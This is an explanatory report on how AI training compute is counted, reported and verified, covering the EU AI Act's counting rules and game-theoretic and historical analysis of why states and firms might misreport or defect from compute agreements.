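# International reporting and tracking of AI compute, and how such regimes hold up against defection

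## What compute is and the three ways to count it

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The word also refers to the hardware that does the calculating. Governments have begun to write rules based on compute. The European Union attaches duties to AI models whose training exceeded a set number of operations, the United States restricts exports of chips above a set speed, and several draft treaties would limit how much compute anyone may use to train a model. Each of these rules needs a count that stays accurate even when a state or a company would gain from a false one.

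No general international regime for reporting compute exists as of December 2026. Any assessment of how one would withstand cheating or withdrawal therefore has to draw on national rules, proposals, and older agreements about coins, budgets, warships and nuclear material, where governments also had reasons to misreport their numbers.

### What an AI chip does

A modern AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer turns the input into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying one grid of numbers by another. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the chip designer Reiner Pope reduced it to one repeated step, multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. An AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of these steps at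 once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), named for their original use in computer graphics. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that is the source of most public figures on compute.

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single multiplication or addition of numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. A multiply-and-add step counts as two FLOP, but some papers count it as one, so the choice of convention can change a reported total by a factor of two. Epoch AI converts those papers' figures, as it explains in its method guide, *Estimation*.

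FLOP is a total, like kilometres driven. A chip's speed is a rate, FLOP per second (FLOP/s), like kilometres per hour. Chip makers confusingly write the rate as "FLOPS". Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format, with an asterisk. In an earlier datasheet, Nvidia (2024) explains that the starred speeds assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers set to zero, and that the speed without it is half as high. The H100's peak without sparsity is therefore about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

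The number format also affects how much chip time a training run needs. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but Epoch AI doesn't adjust for format when it adds up a model's operations. One training run can therefore need about twice as much chip time as another with the same total.

### Training, post-training and inference

Training sets the model's weights. It starts with pre-training, in which the computer works through a vast body of text or images and adjusts the weights to predict it better. Post-training adjusts them further, using selected examples or by rewarding good answers. Inference uses the finished model's weights without changing them (SemiAnalysis, *AI inference*).

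Training and inference compute are hard to separate in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes developers using one model to write training text for another, and models generating their own practice material during training. Both methods consist largely of inference, but both contribute to training. Epoch AI's main total includes pre-training and any pre-trained model that the developer built upon, and it records fine-tuning (a common form of post-training) in a separate column. Others could in good faith count differently. If a treaty required reports of "training compute" without defining what counts, the figures would not be comparable.

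### Operations, chips and hours

A regime can count the operations used for one model, the chips someone owns or has installed, or the time chips spend on each kind of work.

Operations per model come closest to measuring what worries regulators, because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Each figure also belongs to a particular model, so a law can place duties on that model's developer. But the figure leaves out most of what a developer does with its chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the researcher Josh You describes large companies using a lot of compute on experiments to find out which training recipes work. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments of this kind rather than final training runs. A company could double its experiments without changing the reported total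 for any model. That total also doesn't show how many copies of the model are running.

A count of chips gives the most computing their owner could do. Because chips differ in speed, they are usually counted in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, without sparsity, by that of an H100, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65% in units but doubled in computing power, so counting units alone would have missed a good part of the growth.

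The H100-equivalent is based on a chip's rated speed, but running a model also depends on memory and on the links between chips. When Epoch AI took those into account, it found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. A treaty with limits set in H100-equivalents would have captured only the smaller increase. A chip count also doesn't measure use. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

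Chip time by use fills that gap. It is measured in GPU-hours, each of which is one AI chip occupied for one hour, whatever it computes. With a breakdown of GPU-hours, an outsider could see how a company divides its machines between training, experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a rough breakdown for OpenAI, whose compute in 2025 went about half to research and training and half to inference. But a new chip does far more calculation in an hour than an old one, and the company itself decides which jobs to count as "research". It helps that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, because the cloud providers keep their own records of much of that chip time.

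### One cluster, three counts

Converting between the three quantities depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large training runs.

Take 16,000 H100s at 40% utilisation:

16,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

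A day has 86,400 seconds, so the cluster delivers about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day. It uses 384,000 GPU-hours each day. It would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in European law, after about 18 days. Training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI estimates used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take the cluster about 70 days.

At 30% utilisation the daily total falls to 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and at 50% it rises to 6.8 × 10²³. An inspector who knew the exact chip count but not the utilisation could therefore be wrong by a factor of 1.7. Attributing the compute to particular models is harder. In 90 days the cluster delivers about 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for one model well above the European threshold or five models just below it, and the chip count and GPU-hours are the same in both cases.

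### Why regulators chose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for regulating AI through compute. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, so regulators have little hope of controlling them. Large clusters of chips are harder to hide because they fill buildings and use a lot of power. Sellers can also refuse to supply them, and their capacity can be measured.

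Another advantage of training compute is that a regulator can ask for the figure before the model exists, because a developer has to plan its compute before it starts. Tests of dangerous abilities can't be run until there is a model to test. Erben and colleagues call training compute the best proxy available before deployment, but they also say that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer systems gain ability by computing for longer when they answer. Better algorithms also weaken the link, because they achieve the same ability with fewer operations.

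Sastry and colleagues also write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", but "easily" fits only simple cases, such as the peak speed of a chip in a warehouse. The training compute of a model is harder to measure. Erben and colleagues devoted a study to proposing a method, and they left several questions open.

The supply chain for AI chips is very narrow. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI found that the four chip designers above used more than 90% of the world's advanced chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value. A register of new chips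 could therefore start at a few factories.

Its one large gap would be the Ascend chips that Huawei makes through a separate supply chain, which it built up after American export controls cut it off from TSMC. Epoch AI puts them at roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. That share is small, but it is in China, which any serious agreement would need as a member, and the controls that protect the narrow supply chain also give China a reason to build another.

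### Reporting, tracking and verification

Reporting is a party's own statement of its compute. Tracking means following chips from factory to data centre, regardless of what their owners report. Verification means checking a report against evidence that the reporting party does not control.

The owner of the 16,000-chip cluster would report having trained one model with 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A tracker would have the chips' serial numbers and know which building they went to. A verifier might compare the owner's claim with the building's electricity use, or with the billing records of the cloud company that rented out the cluster. Erben and colleagues distinguish confirming the size of a declared training run from establishing that the developer has left none undeclared. The second is much harder because the verifier has no report to start from and must know where the large clusters are, which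 tracking can help establish. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, a range wide enough to suggest that outsiders can follow chips only roughly today.

Existing rules rely mostly on reporting. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. It describes an international system in which developers would give notice before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would confirm the notice before giving developers access to their machines. The brief presents this as an idea that computer scientists are discussing, and it leaves the politics aside.

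### What is public now

Developers rarely publish their training compute. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese firm, was the only company with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, to have shared details of its training methods or compute use. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

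Outside estimates fill the gap, but with wide margins of error. In a list from mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. It graded nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For eight models it gave no number, only a judgement based on the models' quality and their developers' resources. Where it had little beyond test scores, it estimated compute from those scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-v2.

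Epoch AI's database also sorts estimates into confidence classes, which allow for an error of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. The guide gives GPT-4 as an example of the loosest class. Taken literally, that class means a central estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be anything from below 10²⁴ to above 6 × 10²⁶, a range too wide for a regulator to use in enforcing a threshold.

Estimates of hardware are tighter. Most of Epoch AI's figures for chip sales carry a 90% interval whose top is about twice its bottom. For the compute that leading developers were using in December 2025, owned or rented, it published these estimates in September 2026:

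| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that nobody outside can say with confidence which had more.

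Estimates of each country's share of AI compute depend on the counting method. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which adds up known clusters, gives about 75% and 15%. Some of the difference may come from the year and a half between the two estimates. Neither estimate shows who uses the machines, since customers abroad can rent them over the internet.

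Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Yet in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so on that trend a new record in September 2026 would have been around six times as large. Developers may have held back from larger runs and used their chips for experiments and post-training, or someone may have trained a much larger model and kept the figure private. There is too little public information to tell which.

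## Why a state or a firm would misreport

A party can defect from a compute agreement, meaning break it, in four ways. It can report a false figure. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model might report 9 × 10²⁴, which would put the model below the European threshold. It can also hide activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes undeclared work on a cluster that inspectors know about from work on a cluster that nobody declared. In both cases, every figure the party does report may be true.

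A party can also report a true figure that exploits the definition. If a rule counts the operations used to train a model but not those of a second model that generated its training data, a developer can shift work to the second model and report a lower total without lying. There is a precedent in trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty after the Second World War, prohibited import quotas, so when American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese imports, lawyers in the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) leaves open whether this broke the agreement.

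A state can leave the regime openly, without deceiving anyone. It announces its withdrawal, stops reporting and sends the inspectors home. This can even be lawful. The arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, let either side withdraw at short notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

### What states gain

The most obvious motive is military advantage. A state that trained a stronger model while its rivals held back might gain a lead in cyber operations or weapons design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the developer of a more capable system gets most of the benefits but shares the catastrophic risks with everyone. A government could therefore believe that limits are good for the world and still expect to do better by breaking them alone. The MIRI Technical Governance Team,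 which has proposed a treaty to halt superintelligence development, warns that a state might "dash for the finish line" if it thought it could get there before others could stop it.

A state with no wish to lead may cheat because it expects its rivals to. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a game where an unsafe move took a player forward 1.5 steps, while a safe move took them forward one step and cost money. Falling behind drove players to make unsafe moves. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but if they react the same way, a false rumour that a rival has a hidden cluster could do as much damage as a real hidden cluster.

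States also have secrets unrelated to cheating. Inspectors who certify how much compute a data centre holds could learn about its security systems, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). An honest state may therefore keep inspectors out, so a refusal does not by itself show that a state is cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers declarations of who owns which data centres less directly useful to competitors and adversaries, so states may be more willing to report how many chips they have than what the chips do.

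### What firms gain

A firm's most obvious gain from misreporting is avoiding the duties that start at a threshold. A developer whose model took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could fall below the European threshold by understating the figure by a third, and an outsider who didn't know the utilisation could not disprove the lower figure. A developer at ten times the threshold would have to understate its figure by much more, so small false reports near the threshold are the most tempting and the hardest to catch.

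Firms also want to protect trade secrets. Competitors who know how much compute went into training a model can compare that with its test results to see how efficiently the developer trains, and a breakdown of GPU-hours shows them its priorities. A firm trying to impress investors might understate its training compute to look efficient, or overstate its stock of chips to suggest room to grow. Buyers barred by export controls have a reason to lie about who they are and where the chips will run, and the smuggling of chips into China suggests that many do.

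Firms can also press their governments to defect. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects companies that lose business to less careful foreign rivals to lobby against joining an agreement. If their government does join, the same companies could lobby it to leave.

### Who gains by overstating

Some parties gain from reporting figures that are too high, while inspectors naturally look for figures that are too low. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, originally required countries to halve their consumption from 1986 levels. A country that had inflated its 1986 figure would have kept a larger allowance. A treaty that froze compute at a starting level, or cut it from that level, would create the same incentive, and the false report would come before the limits took effect.

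A state might exaggerate its compute to deter a rival or strengthen its position in negotiations. A company raising money or competing for large customers may want to look bigger than it is. When reports divide GPU-hours by use, overstating the hours used by customers can conceal hours spent on training.

Because these motives conflict, a verifier can compare what a company tells different audiences. If it gives investors one figure and its regulator a much lower one for the same chips, at least one is false, and misleading investors is itself an offence in many countries.

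### When compliance pays

A party with a motive to cheat may still comply, because cheating might destroy an agreement it values. Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist, writes that a simple model of this choice, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In the model, two parties decide in each period whether to comply. Each gains in the short run by cheating while the other complies, but both do better when both comply than when neither does.

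Let a party's payoff per period be c while both comply, d while it cheats undetected, and n after the agreement has collapsed, where d > c > n. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a party gives to the next period relative to the present one. Suppose the other party takes k periods to discover the cheating and then stops complying for good.

Complying forever is worth

c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1 − δ)

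Cheating brings d for k periods and n in every period after that:

d(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏn/(1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good when c ≥ d(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏn, which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (d − c)/(d − n)

With d = 5, c = 3 and n = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.50. If the other party discovers the breach after one period, δ must be at least 0.50. If discovery takes four periods, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.50, about 0.84. If a war scare or a technical breakthrough raises d to 9, the right-hand side becomes 6/8, or 0.75, and the minimum δ for four-period discovery rises to 0.93.

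| Payoff from cheating | Lowest δ, discovery after 1 period | Lowest δ, discovery after 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
| d = 5 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| d = 9 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) derives the same condition for trade agreements with k = 1, using the largest temptation a government might face. An agreement that holds in quiet years can therefore fail in a crisis even if no government has become less patient.

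If a period is a year, ordinary impatience is a small problem, because a 5% interest rate gives a δ of about 0.95, which is high enough for every case in the table. But δ also includes the chance that the agreement will still matter next year. If there is a 10% chance each year that it won't, because a government falls or one side pulls decisively ahead, δ drops to about 0.86. If a breach takes four years to discover, that is just high enough in normal times but too low under stress. Discovering the breach within a year would lower the δ required under stress to 0.75, and the agreement would hold.

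Inspectors are rarely certain to discover a breach, however long they have. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) therefore replaces the fixed delay with a probability that monitoring misses a breach until it is too late. If getting ahead unnoticed were worth 9, mutual compliance 3 and mutual racing 1, countries would comply only if that probability were no higher than (3 − 1)/(9 − 1), or 25%. Stronger monitoring makes a missed breach less likely but costs more, and above a certain cost the countries would rather race. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of monitoring is both strong enough and cheap enough. Even then, mutual racing remains a stable outcome, so compliance can last once it begins but is not guaranteed to begin.

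A cheater's head start lasts until the other side responds effectively, which may be long after the breach is discovered. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements that rely on verification with agreements that build restrictions into the chips. Under verification, a state can suddenly break out of the agreement, but its rival can do the same once it finds out. With built-in restrictions, a cheater might spend years secretly learning to defeat them, and its rival would then need time to unlock its own chips. The paper concludes that verification would probably be more stable, provided it can deal with the danger that motivated the agreement.

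### Where the premises fail

The model treats each party as a single decision-maker, but a state is made up of many. Companies own most AI chips, so a government's report depends on what those companies tell it. Chayes and Chayes recall that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from firms in the United States and West Germany, two countries that were presumably willing and able to control such exports. A government could likewise report a false compute figure in good faith, and threatening that government might not deter the company that caused the error.

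The payoffs are also unknown, and in AI people disagree about them extremely. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls a race towards superintelligence self-defeating. A government that agreed would put d below c and have no reason to cheat, while one that expected a decisive military lead might put d far above 9. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that states could trust each other partly because they see each other as rational, with verification to support that trust. But rationality would help only if the other states also believed that winning the race would be a disaster.

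A threat to punish a breach may not be credible, because the injured party would lose its own benefits by ending the agreement and so has a reason to overlook the breach. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a country will carry out a threat to restart development only if it prefers racing to staying behind. A government that considers a race the worst possible outcome may not have that preference, so the governments most worried about AI could have the least credible threats.

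Finally, the condition assumes that a cheater will be worse off if cooperation collapses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models AI firms that agree to slow down, shows why this might not be true. If slowing down means working at half speed and discovery takes a year, a cheating firm gains a lead worth half a year of full-speed progress, and it keeps that lead after its rival starts racing. In the formula, a lasting lead raises the cheater's n. Once n exceeds c, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. The race experiment had a similar imbalance, since the final prize was 100 while the rounds were worth about 36 in total (4 each, with nine rounds on average). Publishing models' capabilities before release would help by shortening the time in which a secret lead can grow.

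### Good faith or enforcement

Chayes and Chayes doubt that calculations of this kind explain most breaches. They argue that governments tend to keep agreements because they negotiated terms that suited them, because officials follow established rules instead of reconsidering every decision, and because they feel bound by law. They call this an assumption, since nobody can measure how often states comply with treaties in general. When states fall short, the usual reasons are ambiguous wording, a lack of means, and the time it takes to change an economy.

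Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of the main ozone-damaging chemicals, as the treaty required. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't produce the data without technical help, so punishing them would not have improved reporting.

Chayes and Chayes also argue that treaties can survive deliberate breaches. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required such radars to be at the edge of the country. The United States protested for years but never seriously considered withdrawing, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. One radar did not threaten the treaty's central bargain that neither side would deploy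 a missile defence.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that good compliance records mostly reflect undemanding treaties. They compare states to school orchestras that rehearse less but make no more mistakes because they have switched to easier music. The important measure is an agreement's depth, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, for example, was shallow because it froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels and let both sides keep improving their weapons.

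Their version of the repeated game shows that deeper cuts require harsher punishment. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and a discount factor δ of 0.95. To support a 5% cut, each must be ready to punish a breach with two periods of high tariffs. Even the threat of permanent punishment can support a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Trade agreements also strengthened enforcement as they became more demanding. Under GATT, a country accused of a breach could veto the ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced GATT and imposed stricter obligations, made approval of retaliation nearly automatic.

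The case of oil tankers supports both sides. From 1954 to 1978 a treaty limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and tankers exceeded the limits many times over. Regulators then required ships to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. Followers of Chayes and Chayes say this happened because the new rule was easier to check. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. Both explanations seem right, and together they are a reason to prefer rules about equipment to rules about conduct. An inspector can check for chips in a building, as a port official can check for tanks in a ship, and can then deny a violator something valuable. Operations that chips performed last year are harder to check, as was oil discharged in mid-ocean.

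Downs and colleagues acknowledge that the treaties at the end of the Cold War count against their argument, because those treaties cut nuclear and conventional forces deeply without strong enforcement provisions. They answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the treaties may have changed less than they appear to have. They also grant that changes in technology, prices and ideas have improved compliance more than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but governments know little about how to produce such changes on purpose.

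The balance between error and cheating in compute reports depends on what the figures are used for. A treaty that only asked states to publish estimates would demand little of them, and most errors would probably come from unclear definitions. States could less plausibly blame a lack of capacity than they could under the ozone treaty, since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China, which have the means to count it. If the same figures triggered a limit on training, states would gain far more by cheating, and the case for enforcement would be much stronger. Chayes and Chayes observe that states treat a missing report as a technical lapse when reporting is not central to the bargain, but it would be central under a compute limit.

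### Escape clauses

Negotiators can also allow for domestic pressure when they write a treaty. Rosendorff and Milner define an escape clause as a provision that lets a country suspend its obligations without violating or ending the agreement. The country does so openly, accepts a penalty, and later returns to compliance. Governments that suspended the convertibility of their currencies into gold sometimes expected to restore it in the same way. Escape clauses are most useful when leaders can't predict the domestic pressure they will face. They also make agreements easier to reach, because no government has to accept terms it could never relax.

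The penalty for using an escape clause has to be high enough to deter routine use but low enough that a party in a crisis prefers the clause to cheating. With the earlier payoffs, discovery after one period, a δ of 0.60 and rare crises, keeping the agreement is worth (0.60/0.40) × (3 − 1) = 3 to each party. Without an escape clause, a party complies in a normal period, when cheating gains 2, but cheats in a crisis, when it gains 6, and the agreement ends. If there is a clause with a penalty of 2.5, the party won't use it in a normal period, because the penalty exceeds the gain of 2. In a crisis, using the clause gives the party a net gain of 3.5 and preserves the agreement, while cheating would gain 6 but lose a future worth 3, for a net gain of 3. If the penalty were below 2, the party would use the clause all the time, and if it were above 3, the party would rather break the agreement in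 a crisis.

Evidence from trade law suggests that countries use exceptions to the rules more often when they don't have to compensate those they harm. Under GATT's main escape clause, a country had to compensate the exporters it harmed or face equivalent retaliation. In the United States, industries filed 92 cases under the domestic version of the clause between 1975 and 1990, and 13 of them won protection. A country can impose anti-dumping duties without compensation if it alleges unfairly low prices, and governments worldwide have used these duties more than 2,000 times since 1970. The two counts cover different countries and years, so the comparison is rough.

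A compute treaty could not simply copy the escape clauses in trade agreements. When a country removes a temporary tariff, trade can recover, but a country that suspends a training limit for a year keeps the model it trained. Escape clauses would fit duties that a party can make up later, such as a deadline for publishing figures or a scheduled inspection. Even for these duties, a party could invent an emergency. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies agreements in which only each government knows how much political pressure it faces. Similarly, a state that delayed its compute report might be protecting a sensitive site or hiding a training run, and other states could not tell which from the request. Treaty drafters could limit how often a party may delay and require it to preserve its records so that inspectors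 can check them later.

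## Counting operations: the European Union's rules for training compute

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains the most detailed official procedure for counting training compute. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models and bases its enforcement on these guidelines. The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

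### Thresholds and deadlines

A model normally falls under the rules for general-purpose AI if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. Its developer has to document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover. The threshold is only an indication. A model that can only transcribe speech stays outside the rules even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP.

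The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classes it as posing systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

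A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before pre-training starts. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explains the method. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold sends nothing but has to keep tracking the total, because any further training it does counts towards the same model. If pre-training took 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer adds 0.3 × 10²⁵ of post-training a year after release, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the developer must notify.

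A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the cutoff is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original total, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications are so large today. Chains of modifications could become a problem, though. If three unrelated companies in turn each added 30% to the total they inherited, the last model would have 2.2 times the compute of the original, and on a literal reading none of the three would have exceeded the cutoff.

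### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers may use any method of estimation, and the annex describes two. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

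The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design requires. For many language models it comes down to this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, which are mostly the model's weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per weight for each token. Predicting the next token takes 2, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about 4 more. The formula applies to dense models, which use every weight for every token. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so a developer that put the full parameter count into the formula would overstate the training compute.

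Take a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A cluster of 16,000 H100s at 40% utilisation delivers about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so it needs 5.7 million seconds, or about 66 days, to train this model. A developer using the hardware-based method would start from the 66 days and reach the same total:

16,000 × (5.7 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

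Real estimates rarely agree this closely. A developer that took H from the chip's headline specification, which assumes sparsity, would get 7.2 × 10²⁵. "Utilisation" can also be misread, because monitoring software often reports it as the share of time a chip is busy. A chip can be busy nearly all the time while running at 40% of its peak speed, and a developer that entered 100% would report 9.0 × 10²⁵. Chips may also discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. The annex excludes this repeated work, but a hardware-based count can include it by accident. If the chips recalculate all of these results, the count is about 8 FLOP per weight per token instead of 6, which is a third too high.

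One of the annex's examples shows how much a compute estimate depends on the assumed utilisation. The developer of a one-billion-parameter model had published only that training took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and estimated 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP; at 40%, the estimate would be a fifth lower.

A verifier can check the two methods against each other because they depend on different records. The developer keeps its parameter and token counts secret, while a cloud company that rents out the chips also knows how many there were and for how long. Erben and colleagues therefore list agreement between the two methods among the possible ways to verify a declared total. To report a false total, a developer would have to falsify both sets of numbers consistently. It could still understate the total substantially by misreporting utilisation, if nobody verified that figure.

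### What belongs in the total

The formulas are only useful once a developer knows which work to count. The annex's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples on both sides:

| Activity | Counted towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer throws away | Yes |
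| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model's abilities and safety | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during post-training | No |
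| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is training data generated by the model being trained or by another model. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100.

The annex doesn't explicitly mention failed training runs. If a developer abandons a run and starts again from scratch, the compute used in the abandoned run probably doesn't count, because it helped the final model only through what the engineers learned. If a run crashes and the developer resumes from a saved copy, the compute used up to that copy clearly counts. It is less clear whether the compute used between the saved copy and the crash counts, because it adjusted weights but those adjustments are not in the final model.

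The exclusion for public data gives developers a lawful way to lower their total. Suppose a developer spends 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training, 0.2 × 10²⁵ on post-training and 0.3 × 10²⁵ on generating private training text. The total, 1.2 × 10²⁵, is over the threshold. If the developer publishes the text, the total drops to 0.9 × 10²⁵ with no change to the model. Publishing would also give competitors valuable data, so few developers are likely to do it just to lower their total. The Commission excludes public data because developers may not be able to tell public synthetic data from other public text.

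Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger parent, could matter more. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the example generates a trillion tokens of private training text for a model a tenth of its size. Generating the text takes 2 FLOP per weight per token, or 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the smaller model on 15 trillion tokens, including that text, takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model's total is 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold, even though training its parent took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

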